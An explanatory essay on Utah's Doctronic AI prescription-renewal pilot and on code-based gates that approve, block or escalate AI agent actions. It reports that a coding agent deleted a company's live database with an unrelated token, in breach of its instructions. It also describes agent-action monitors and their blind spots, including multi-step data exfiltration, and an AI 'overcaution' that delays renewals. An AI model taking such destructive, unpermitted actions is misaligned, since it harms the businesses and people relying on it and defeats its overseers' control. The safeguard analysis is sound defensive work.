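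The workflow has two clear cross-checks, with different responses to a mismatch. One compares the name on the label with the verified identity. If the software can't match them or can't read the label, it fails closed, turning the patient away with an email address for technical support and without escalating the case. The other compares the label with pharmacy records from Surescripts. If those records show that she now takes 20 mg, the case goes to a provider licensed in Utah.

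Schedule B also requires the AI to refer a case that falls outside the guidelines, raises a safety concern, contains conflicting information, suggests a complication from the drug or exceeds a predetermined threshold for "clinical complexity". The patient can ask for a human physician at any point.

The comparison with Surescripts is good at catching an outdated label but much weaker at catching an outdated prescription. Suppose a hospital told the woman last week to stop taking lisinopril because her kidneys were failing. Her bottle and the pharmacy record would still match at 10 mg, because both come from the earlier prescription and neither includes the decision to stop. This is the same kind of shared fault as the clinic scale left in pounds. Only the chatbot's questions could reveal the change, and only if she understood it and mentioned it.

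Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges this weakness in its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which contrasts a full medical record, "a clinical narrative", with Surescripts, "a fill record". The full record may contain laboratory results, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses, allergies and hospital discharge notes, none of which Surescripts reliably includes. The office also notes that a doctor may have stopped or changed a drug while the dispensing data still list the old prescription as active.

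Schedule B also doesn't specify what happens if the Surescripts query fails or finds no record. If the software treated "no answer" as "no newer prescription found", it would let an unchecked renewal through. Doctronic may have made the software refuse or escalate in that case, as a careful developer would, but the agreement doesn't explicitly require it.

### Limits on what the software can send

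The agreement also limits which actions the AI can take. Schedule C lists 192 drugs, and the company may not use its AI to renew any others. The AI may not start a new prescription, change a dose or handle controlled substances (drugs such as opioids, which the law restricts because of the risk of abuse). Patients may have only a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician again, though Schedule B gives no number.

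For the woman on lisinopril, this leaves four possible outcomes: the same pills for another 30, 60 or 90 days, or no automatic renewal. A model that drafts new prescriptions has far more options, since it could propose any dose of any drug. Software could reject a tenfold overdose or an invented drug name without using any information about the patient's health, because neither is among the permitted outcomes.

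A post-check for these limits would be short and need no clinical judgement. It would look up the drug on the list, compare the drug, dose and schedule with the latest pharmacy record, and confirm that the duration is one of the three allowed. It is less clear whether Doctronic built such a check. The best evidence is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months after launch. It mentions "hard stops" against unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances, but no equivalent stops for the other limits.

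According to the same page, an outside security test identified potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use, but the Office thought the safeguards substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users. Doctronic responds that text from the chatbot cannot authorise a prescription. If so, a separate step must authorise prescriptions, but Schedule B doesn't describe how that step works.

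The main clinical danger is that the system will renew a drug the patient should no longer take, and these limits would permit that even if they were perfectly enforced. The drug list is meant to reduce this danger by leaving out the medicines for which it is greatest. According to the memorandum, the list excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

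The signed list doesn't fit that description very well. It includes levothyroxine, for the thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) points out that both need blood tests for safe use. It also includes metformin, for diabetes, which the memorandum itself gives as an example of a drug for which kidney tests are relevant. State officials have said the renewals are for specific chronic conditions, yet the list has a cough suppressant and a combined cough and cold remedy.

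### Whether the escalation triggers are fixed rules

Schedule B contains a "Red Flag Risk Identification System". Its stated purpose is to identify high-risk situations, medication errors and dangerous drug interactions, and to bring in a physician at once. Schedule B places the system under a monitoring platform that uses "advanced machine learning algorithms", and lists no flags. The system could be a fixed table of forbidden drug combinations, a neural network's risk score or a mixture of the two.

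The phrase "predetermined safety thresholds" also leaves unclear whether the rules depend on a model's output. A rule that escalates every case with a complexity score above 0.7 has a fixed threshold, but if a language model produces the score, the rule will miss any case that the model wrongly scores below it. A triage rule that reads a model's list of symptoms has the same weakness.

The monitoring platform also has a language model review every patient conversation. This second model may catch mistakes, but it could easily miss the same errors as the model it reviews, especially if both work from the same transcript without the laboratory results. The company also plans to train the AI on clinical outcomes and regularly update its safety parameters. These changes may well improve the system, but a physician's findings about the software may no longer apply six months later.

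The agreement requires Doctronic to escalate certain kinds of case but doesn't specify how much of the escalation is code that training can't alter. The label comparison, the drug list and the ban on controlled substances would be easy to implement as fixed rules, but judging "clinical complexity" almost certainly requires either a model or a much more specific definition.

The memorandum proposes triggers much closer to red flags. For three drugs that reduce clotting (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel), the software would ask patients about unusual bruising, blood in the urine or stools, coughing up blood, neurological signs of bleeding in the brain, newly started painkillers such as aspirin, and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. A program can apply that rule without judgement, but the answers come from the patient, who may not have noticed a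 slow internal bleed.

Another proposal for these drugs would partly solve that problem. No renewal would go to the pharmacy until current laboratory values were on file, whatever the patient reported. The patient would also have to see a physician around day 90 and twice a year after that. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic that can disturb the body's salts, the Office wanted a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill. It also wanted to ban automatic renewal of short, tapering courses of steroids and to remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list.

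These proposals are in tension with the rest of the memorandum, which considers whether patients should have to share their medical records. A strict version would let the AI renew a prescription only if it could retrieve the patient's record, or if the patient agreed to a free video appointment that would create one. The Office preferred a soft warning to this hard block. Doctronic would recommend both options, but the patient could decline and give a reason. The Office chose this version partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a hard block would be especially hard on them. It also argued that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a record matters most. But if a blood thinner needs current laboratory values before release, and Surescripts doesn't reliably have them, somebody still has to obtain that part of the record.

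Utah seems to have acted on at least some of this. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the medical board, lists improved record requirements, a clarified process for certain drugs and the removal of one unnamed drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, written seven months into the pilot, reports 191 drugs, one fewer than the signed list.

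### Three phases of physician review

Until the software has a track record, the strongest safeguard is a person. Schedule B reduces physicians' involvement in three phases:

| Phase | Cases covered | Physician review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, after the prescription has gone |
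| Three | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Published accounts disagree about what the figure of 250 refers to. In the signed agreement it means patients overall, since the text refers to "the first 250 patients processed through the system" and doesn't mention groups of drugs. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, also applies it to patients overall, but Nonalgorithmic gives 250 requests in each group of medicines. The director of the Office can amend Schedule B in writing, so the per-group count may describe a later change.

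The choice matters a good deal for the less common drugs. Schedule C sorts its drugs into nine classes. If those are the groups, physicians would review 2,250 requests in advance, instead of the requests of 250 patients. The class of drugs that reduce clotting contains five drugs. If each of 250 patients renewed one drug, and requests were spread evenly over the list, physicians would see only six or seven requests from that class before phase one ended. Reviewing 250 requests from that class would be far more informative.

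Even a clean record over 250 renewals is fairly weak evidence. The formula for failure-free tests would put the upper limit on the rate of bad renewals at 3/250, or 1.2%, with 95% confidence. Another 1,000 clean renewals would lower the limit to 0.24%. Both limits are respectable for a small pilot, but even the lower one would allow up to 24 bad renewals in every 10,000.

In phase two, the physician's review moves to "after the fact", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). A physician who finds a mistake then has to reach the patient, who may already be taking the pills. This delay is tolerable when a drug takes months to do harm, but much less so when someone with a bleeding ulcer is taking a blood thinner. In phase three, physicians would see at most one in ten unsafe renewals, unless a complaint, a pharmacist or the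 software flagged the others.

State officials told the medical board in April that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety in phase one before phase two begins, so the patient count alone doesn't advance the pilot. In July, Perrone (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that physicians were still reviewing every order and that the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. The pilot was therefore still in phase one in July, and the figures published since then don't show whether it has moved to the next phase.

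The agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025 and allowed one extension of up to 12 more. Nonalgorithmic described the service as still operating in November 2026, so the state has presumably extended the agreement.

### Results to September 2026

About three months after launch, the state had received two monthly reports and no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its system and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and rated them from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because most measurements of benefits were due in later phases.

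After five months, clinicians had agreed with the AI's renewal recommendations in most cases, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. According to the state's slides, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a sensible comparison because two doctors will not always make the same decision about the same patient.

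The slides also describe the system as showing "overcaution, which is good". Zach Boyd, who heads the Office, similarly told the Associated Press, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the AI often passes uncontroversial decisions to doctors. These false stops are probably the better kind of error at this stage, but they use up the physician time that the pilot is meant to save.

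They can also harm patients if nobody deals with them quickly. A patient may stop taking a heart drug if a renewal goes unsent for three weeks. Separately from the pilot, Utah lets a pharmacist dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber if the patient is already taking a non-controlled drug and the pharmacy has it on file. The refill can cover 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Like the simple controller in a Simplex system, it keeps treatment going within narrow limits while someone resolves the problem.

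The most detailed figures come from data that Doctronic reported to the state, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. KUER published them on 22 October 2026, and Nonalgorithmic summarises them. From January to September, the service received 2,317 refill requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or under 26%. The company has publicly claimed 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians, rather than an official auditor, are now reviewing the company's figures for the state. In 13 of the renewals that physicians had reviewed, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI over safety concerns.

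The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases but completed only a quarter of requests. The two figures probably have different denominators. If the 72% rate held through September and every recommended renewal went through, the 600 completed renewals would have come from about 830 decisions. Roughly 1,500 other requests would then have ended before the AI reached a decision, perhaps because the patient gave up, the photograph was unreadable or the drug wasn't on the list. If this is roughly right, the simple checks at the start stop far more requests than the AI's clinical judgement does.

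The 13 safety concerns are hard to interpret without knowing how many renewals the physicians reviewed. They would be 2.2% of 600 renewals but 6.5% of 200. Either rate could be consistent with 97% agreement overall and with no known harm, since a physician who reviews a renewal before it goes out can stop it. But the concerns suggest that physicians were still catching things the software missed, which is a reason for caution about removing their review.

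An overall agreement rate is also a poor measure of missed hazards. Suppose 5 renewals in 1,000 are dangerous. Software that approved every request would agree with a perfect physician 99.5% of the time and miss all five. The state's agreement with Doctronic partly addresses this by requiring the company to report separate agreement rates for renewals that the AI accepted and those it denied. The AI's approval rate among renewals that physicians thought unsafe would be more useful. To estimate that rate with any precision, the state would need many more unsafe cases than 600 ordinary renewals are likely to contain, or a set of invented cases that includes them.

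### The medical board's objections and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They also argued that a refill is a clinical decision that requires someone to reconsider the dose, check for side effects and new interactions, and ask whether the drug still works. Without this review, they argued, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

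Alan Smith, the board's chair, gave the Associated Press a more specific example. The list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer or another condition that causes internal bleeding. Smith often finds that a patient's history or situation has changed after six months. The cross-check can miss such a change because the label and the pharmacy record can still match.

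The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a licensed physician was approving every renewal before it went out, and that the AI had to ask about side effects, interactions and allergies and escalate complex or conflicting cases. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the Office could change or cancel it at any time, and they invited the board to help review the data. But Perrone notes that none of the five AI specialists on the board overseeing the refill programme is a doctor.

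The reply is a fairly strong defence of phase one. A physician who approves each renewal in advance is doing roughly what physicians already do, perhaps with a more complete history. The reply is much weaker for the later phases, when renewals take effect without a physician's prior approval. Those phases are the purpose of the pilot, and the board's clinical objections apply mainly to them.

The May memorandum makes a better case for the later phases by comparing the AI with how prescriptions are renewed elsewhere. In ordinary practices, a covering clinician often handles a queue of refill requests without looking closely at recent tests. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients whose earlier records they don't have. Most states let pharmacists continue a patient's treatment based on the dispensing history alone if they can't reach the prescriber. So requiring a full record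 would hold Doctronic to a standard that several existing services don't meet.

The Office acknowledges that this comparison has limits. Emergency doctors may also lack a patient's record, but they can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know the patient personally. Changes over time also matter most in long-term treatment, which is the kind Doctronic renews. The board described how physicians should handle refills, while the Office described how physicians often handle them in practice. The rate of unsafe renewals in ordinary practice would help settle the dispute, but neither document gives it.

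The Office also cites an estimate that 125,000 people in the United States die each year because they don't take their medicines. Missed refills are a hazard too, so this harm should count in judging the pilot. But the service reduces it only for patients who would otherwise have gone without their medicines, and the pilot hasn't yet shown how many of them it reaches.

Other critics have focused on accountability and on what data the software can access. Nonalgorithmic quotes an article in JAMA Internal Medicine by Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues, who found nothing in public materials to show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. They also noted that Doctronic's terms of service denied a physician–patient relationship and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The memorandum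 proposed removing the company's malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue.

Bressman (2026) called Utah's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*. Bressman, of the University of Pennsylvania, doesn't oppose AI prescribing in itself, but told the Associated Press that it should have to meet rigorous standards like those for human doctors, who train and take exams for years before they get a licence.

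### Legion Health and the later pilots

Utah's separate agreement with Legion Health, which covers renewals of psychiatric medicines, is in one respect stricter on paper than its agreement with Doctronic. It includes stop conditions and sets thresholds of over 98% and over 99% for agreement between the AI and physicians. Doctronic's Schedule B lists measures such as approval rates and agreement with physicians, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The state told the medical board that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before it advances, which leaves officials to decide what is good enough after seeing the results.

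A threshold fixed in advance is harder to relax under pressure. Doctronic's claimed 97% agreement would fail both of Legion's thresholds, though the two companies may measure agreement differently. Exceeding 98% over 250 decisions would allow Doctronic at most four disagreements, and exceeding 99% over 1,000 decisions would allow at most nine.

With samples this small, software that falls short of the threshold can pass by chance. A system whose true agreement rate was 97% would have about a one-in-eight chance of passing the 98% test on 250 decisions. Software can also score well on overall agreement while missing the few cases that matter. A stop condition that always ends an automatic renewal when a specific fact is present protects the patient even if cases like this are too rare to affect the agreement rate, provided that the software receives that fact.

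In October 2026 the programme expanded beyond renewals. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. The new work includes acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and the state has brought in outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). About 40 further proposals are awaiting review, according to the slides for the medical board.

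The acne pilot lets the AI issue a first prescription, while Doctronic's agreement has a basic limit that allows only renewals. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must review every case in the acne pilot. This stricter rule seems right, because a first prescription has no earlier one to match. With a renewal, software can at least compare the drug and dose with a label and a pharmacy record, and Doctronic's system relies on that comparison for most of its automated checking.

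## Software agents: rules that approve or refuse each action before it runs

Doctronic's software can either renew a prescription for one of three periods or decline to renew it. A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs commands on a computer, can do almost anything its user could do on that computer. Its dangerous actions are therefore much harder to list in advance.

On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes, when it ran into a mismatch in its login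 credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. It sent a single deletion request, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live data, which was gone within nine seconds.

Crane had created that token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The volume's backups seemed to be gone too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

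Railway later recovered all the data, according to its own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The company keeps separate off-site backups, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent ignored instructions not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them. The published evidence for this is a little weaker than it sounds, because the rule Crane quotes comes from an explanation the agent wrote afterwards, and it forbids destructive commands in *git*, the program that tracks changes to source code. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, though it is clearly the kind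 of action the rule was meant to prevent. Crane says the rule is consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and with PocketOS's own project rules.

### Instructions and enforced rules

An instruction in a prompt is text the model takes into account, so it usually influences what the model does but can't block a command that violates it. Crane concludes that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing". A rule in code, like the clinic's dose limit, applies even if the model misinterprets or ignores its instructions.

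But a coded rule covers only the cases somebody wrote into it. If PocketOS had coded the quoted rule word for word, the code would have blocked destructive git commands but allowed the volume deletion. A model can generalise from "no destructive git commands" to "don't delete the database", though it didn't here. Moving a rule from the prompt into code makes it binding, but somebody still has to work out exactly what it should cover.

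Railway already had a suitable rule in code, but it covered only one of the two ways to delete a volume. When a person deleted a volume on the company's website, the deletion took effect after 48 hours and could be undone until then. The agent instead used Railway's API (its interface for other software), where deletions ran at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay there too. A check works only on requests that pass through it, and an agent may well use a route that the website's designers weren't thinking about.

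Limiting the token would also have been a fixed rule, and probably the simplest one available. Crane complains that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. These options mostly restrict where a token works. Crane also wanted to restrict what a token can do, which seems more useful here because a token for managing the live site's domains has to work in the live environment.

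Crane also asks for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name would add little protection, since an agent could do that too. A message to a person's phone is much better, provided the agent can't read and answer it.

### How a gate decides

Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, catalogue thirteen ways of combining language models with rules. They call the one that matters most here "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". For an agent, it works roughly as follows:

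1. The model proposes an action as a structured record, such as "refund, order 4417", instead of carrying it out.
2. Code checks the form of the record: whether the action is on the list of permitted actions, and whether the order exists.
3. Code looks up the relevant facts and tests the proposal against a list of rules.
4. The result is to allow the action, refuse it or escalate it to a person. Only an allowed action reaches the software that carries it out.

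This is a post-check on every action, and software engineers often call it a gate. Handschuh and colleagues add that the gate should accept a proposal on evidence that rules can check, and give the model's stated confidence no special weight. They also want it to distinguish four cases, which need different responses: a failed call, a reply in the wrong format, an unclear judgement and an unknown fact. For example, software can repeat a call that timed out, but it shouldn't keep repeating a proposal that a rule has refused.

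Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Route Before Response*, built a gate of this kind, called RouteBR, for customer service at a financial institution. The model reads the customer's message and proposes one action and one object, such as a particular investment fund. It sees neither the rules nor the facts they depend on, so it can't adjust its proposal to whatever the rules currently permit. Code then computes the decision:

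b(a, z, R) = decision of rule j, where j is the rule with the lowest priority number among all rules in R for which rule(a, z) is true.

Here a is the proposed action, z is the current state (for instance, whether the customer has proved their identity) and R is the list of rules. The first rule that matches determines whether the action is approved or refused.

Suppose an online shop uses the same function for refunds, with five rules. RouteBR's rules can only test whether a field has a given value, so other software first uses the shop's records to mark each condition "yes" or "no".

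| Priority | Condition | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | The customer's bank has disputed the payment | Hand to staff |
| 20 | The customer's identity is unverified | Reject |
| 30 | The order cost more than £100 | Hand to staff |
| 40 | Delivery was more than 30 days ago | Reject |
| 99 | (none) | Allow |

A customer with a verified identity asks for a refund on headphones, and the model proposes "refund, order 4417". The order cost £180 and arrived 40 days ago, and there is no dispute. Rules 30, 40 and 99 all match. Rule 30 has the lowest number, so the case goes to staff. If the shop had swapped the numbers of rules 30 and 40, the customer would have got a rejection. In RouteBR's tests, more than one rule (not counting the final one) matched in 23 of 320 cases, so the numbering mattered there too.

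Now suppose the order cost £60 and arrived last week. Only rule 99 matches, so the rules allow the refund. Before issuing it, code checks whether the model identified the order. If the customer has bought two pairs of headphones and the model couldn't tell which pair the message meant, the model will have marked the order as "unresolved", and the software asks the customer.

The model may also list up to two alternative actions, but the software only records them and doesn't run them if a rule blocks the first choice. Software that tried alternatives until one passed would in effect be searching for gaps in the rules. Abdelwahab describes a similar tendency in agents, which often keep going after a mistake and sometimes make things worse.

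When the first matching rule decides, one badly numbered rule can cancel others. If somebody at the shop added "long-standing customer: allow" with priority 5, those customers would skip the identity check and every other rule. Another pattern in Handschuh and colleagues' catalogue, the "Fail-Safe Union", collects verdicts from several sources and applies the strictest, treating a missing verdict as a reason for caution. A new "allow" could then never cancel an existing "reject". However, exceptions become harder to write, because each one has to go into the rule it modifies.

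### What happens when no rule matches

The full title of Cao and colleagues' paper calls the system "fail-closed", which is accurate for malformed or invalid proposals. If the model names an action or object that isn't on the list, it gets one chance to correct the format of its answer. If the answer is still invalid, the software stops. Engineers can choose the kind of stop, but the program won't start if they configure it to continue instead of stopping.

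Rule 99, by contrast, allows any listed action that no earlier rule has caught. Suppose the shop starts selling gift cards, and a customer spends one and then asks for a refund on it. If nobody has written a rule about spent gift cards, the refund goes through. RouteBR therefore fails closed when it can't identify the action or object, but allows a listed action when no rule covers the case.

A missing fact can also create a gap in the rules. If the identity service is down and leaves its field blank, a rule that looks for the value "unverified" won't match, and the request may fall through to rule 99. RouteBR has a rule for unavailable services, which would help if the software detects the outage.

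Cao and colleagues defend the final rule by arguing that every decision should trace back to a named rule, so that engineers can replay it later. That is a good reason to have a final rule, but one that rejected everything would serve the purpose equally well. The shop would then have to write out what it permits: a verified customer, no dispute, an order of £100 or less, delivery within 30 days. Any case nobody had thought of would cause a false stop instead of a missed hazard. False stops annoy customers, who complain, so the shop finds out about them, whereas it may never find out about a refund it shouldn't have paid.

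Allowing actions by default is more defensible in RouteBR than elsewhere, because the model can choose from only five kinds of action, none of which is deleting a database. For a coding agent that can run any command, the same final rule would allow every command that the earlier rules didn't cover. A final rule that escalates seems better there, at least for commands that change or delete something.

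### Rules in code against rules in a prompt

Cao and colleagues compared the gate with giving the rules to the model. They wrote 600 test cases based on patterns in real, confidential customer requests, and three engineers from the institution reviewed the cases. On the 200 main test cases, RouteBR reached the right final outcome in 97.5%. When the same model made the decision itself, with the same rules and facts in its prompt, it was right in 95.5%. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.344).

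Without the rules, the model did far worse. It chose the right kind of action in 94% of the main cases but reached the right outcome in only 41%, mostly because it went ahead when it should have stopped. Tests that score only whether a model understood the request can miss such failures.

In another test, Cao and colleagues wrote 40 pairs of cases. The two requests in each pair were identical, but one fact in the records differed, so one request should go ahead and the other should be stopped. The model with the rules in its prompt got all 40 pairs right, while RouteBR got 37. In the three pairs RouteBR got wrong, its rules correctly stopped one request, but its model had confused two services, so the customer whose request went ahead would have got the wrong service.

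The results on unsafe approvals don't distinguish the two designs either. Across the main and paired cases, 166 requests should have been refused. RouteBR approved none of them, and the model with the rules in its prompt approved one. By the formula for failure-free tests, zero unsafe approvals in 166 is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.8%. Handschuh and colleagues also acknowledge that a model alone did as well as the combination, or better, in some of their measurements.

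A good model follows written rules very well on ordinary requests, so the case for enforcing them in code rests on the rare times when it doesn't. RouteBR can carry out an action only when the deciding rule is "allow", whatever the model or the wording of the request. When Cao and colleagues tried six models behind the same gate, accuracy ranged from 95.6% to 97.5%, and none caused an unsafe approval.

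RouteBR's rules check the same record that the software acts on, whereas a triage rule checks a model's list of symptoms. If the model mistakes a request to sell shares for a request for information, the rules about selling don't apply, and the software only provides information. The customer gets poor service, but the software doesn't sell any shares without permission.

### Looking inside the action

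A rule about "reading files" can't do much if it sees only that the agent wants to read a file. Reading a manual is harmless, and reading a file of passwords may not be. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, describe a gate that looks at both the type of action and the details. The agent submits a plan of one or more steps before any of them runs. Nine fixed rules then look for the following:

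- missing permissions
- irreversible actions
- access to sensitive data
- connections to outside networks
- spending over budget
- suspicious patterns
- security changes of unclear scope
- operations on very broad sets of files or data
- privileged actions prompted by untrusted text

A separate inspector, also fixed, searches the details of each step for passwords, sensitive file locations, sensitive database tables and suspicious web addresses. Each finding has a severity. A small statistical model, trained on example plans, also gives the plan a risk score between 0 and 1. The gate then works down this list and takes the first response that applies:

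| Findings | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Two or more critical | Block |
| One critical, risk score 0.75 or higher | Block |
| One critical, lower risk score | Ask the user to confirm |
| At least one high | Ask the user to confirm |
| At least one medium | Return the plan for revision |
| None of these, risk score 0.70 or higher | Ask the user to confirm |
| Anything else | Allow |

Under the third line, a single critical finding from a fixed rule blocks the action only if the learned score is high enough. Otherwise the system asks the user, who may approve the action in a hurry. Hossain and colleagues write elsewhere that a critical violation triggers a block whatever the score, but under this table that is true only when there are at least two critical violations. Anyone who wants a particular rule to always block an action would have to change the table.

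In the test on 128 invented plans, the full system caught 97 of 103 unsafe plans and wrongly stopped one of 25 safe ones. The gain was most striking on 19 plans involving sensitive data. The nine rules alone had an F1 score of 0.273 on these plans, which corresponds to catching three, while the full system caught all 19. The inspector produced this gain, which makes sense because the danger lay in which file or table the agent planned to access.

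The size of the gain is uncertain, however, because the published figures conflict. The results by category show that the nine rules alone caught 78 of the 103 unsafe plans, or 76%, but the paper's comparison of components lists 94% both for the rules alone and for the rules with the inspector. The conclusion that a gate should read the details of an action is still sensible, but the exact numbers are not reliable.

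With the learned score, the system correctly blocked 35 unsafe plans that it would otherwise have asked the user about, and the share of plans that got exactly the right response rose from 37% to 64%. The score didn't help the system detect any more unsafe plans in this test.

All six unsafe plans that the full system missed belonged to a category where the danger builds up over several turns. For example, an agent might read a confidential file, summarise it, and later send the summary to an outside address. Each step may pass when checked alone. Hossain and colleagues therefore made the gate keep a record of which sensitive data the agent has seen, which permissions it has used, how much it has spent and how often it has attempted something unsafe. In 95 invented conversations with a dangerous turn, the gate caught none of the dangerous turns without this record and all of them with it.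 It also allowed all 25 harmless conversations. The same team wrote both the conversations and the rules for using the record, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, but the record clearly helps the gate catch dangers that single-step checks miss.

NEXUS did much worse on 200 plans that the team deliberately wrote without matching the vocabulary of its rules. It stopped 16 of 35 safe plans and allowed between 14% and 21% of the unsafe ones, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, was better at detecting unsafe plans on the same test, but took about 1.2 seconds per plan, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for NEXUS. A one-second delay is long for some software, but it is not a serious problem when an agent is about to delete something.

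### When the danger isn't in the wording

Yang (2026) argues in *AgentTrust* that fixed rules can handle dangerous commands that look dangerous, but not those that look exactly like routine work, however many rules people write. A command to erase an entire disk looks dangerous because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to run it on a working server. A command to read a stored password looks routine because an engineer may use it to repair a fault, though a thief may use the same command to steal the password.

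To test this, Yang started with a set of 170 rules and wrote an additional set for cloud services, using development examples. He then tried both versions on 189 new actions that neither set had been written for. A system had to choose the right one of four verdicts: allow, warn, hold for human review or block. The original rules chose correctly for 48% of the actions, and the larger set for 56%. In three categories where the danger depends mostly on meaning, the extra rules made no difference at all:

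| Category | Original rules | With extra rules | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Databases | 29% | 29% | 86% |
| Installing outside software | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Monitoring and harmless look-alikes | 59% | 59% | 78% |
| Network traffic | 52% | 65% | 83% |
| Automated building and deployment | 36% | 48% | 96% |
| Cloud accounts and passwords | 40% | 70% | 100% |

The extra rules improved results for network traffic by 13 points and automated deployment by 12. Yang's table labels both categories as meaning-based, although he writes that the rules moved every meaning-based category by zero points. Overall accuracy understates how useful the extra rules were. They cut the share of dangerous actions that got through, with or without a warning, from 53% to 33%, and caused no additional false stops. That is a large improvement for a safety check, but 33% is still far too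 high. The three strongest language models Yang tried as judges missed between 1% and 5% of dangerous actions.

Yang also points out that if a harmless command and a harmful one are the same string of characters, no rule that reads only that string can tell them apart. But a rule can also check other information. In each of Cao and colleagues' 40 pairs of requests, the customer's words were identical, and the rules stopped the right request every time because they looked up a fact in the records.

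The PocketOS deletion seems to be a case of this kind. The same request could have been reasonable for an unused volume. Its wording did not show that this volume held live data, but Railway's software could have looked up which services were using the volume. A rule such as "no agent may delete a volume that a live service is using" can be applied without judging the agent's intentions. When the decision depends on somebody's purpose and no record contains that purpose, the options are to have a model judge, have a person judge, or forbid the action altogether.

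Hossain and colleagues found the same limit. On a public set of 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless ones that often use the same tools, their gate flagged about 70% of the harmful tasks and 68% of the harmless ones, which is barely better than flagging tasks at random.

The rules are still worth keeping, because on 630 actions of the kind they had been written for, they chose the right verdict in 95.4% of cases, more often than any of the models alone. Keeping the rules and letting a model make the verdict stricter when it was confident worked best on these actions. It raised accuracy to 98.3% and cut the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.1% to 0.9%. On the 189 unfamiliar actions, though, this combination was less accurate than the strongest model alone (about 78% against 85%), partly because the rules wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless actions and the model could not overrule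 them.

### Several judges before one gate

A gate that has to rely on a model's judgement can at least use more than one model. In Semantic Quorum Assurance, several models interpret the action, and fixed code then determines the outcome from their verdicts. A simple version might allow an action only if two models approve it and no red flag applies, and escalate it otherwise.

How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes, as with any cross-check. Yang wanted to store past verdicts as examples for the judge to consult, but found that storing one model's verdicts unchecked was almost useless because about 30% of them were wrong. He therefore kept only the verdicts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 had both reached separately. In his experiments, the two models agreed in 62% of cases, and 97% of those shared verdicts were correct.

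A gate that required the same agreement would therefore be far more reliable than one model, but it would send 38 of every 100 cases this difficult to a person. About 3% of the agreed verdicts would still be wrong. Both models came from the same company, so some of those errors may well come from faults they share.

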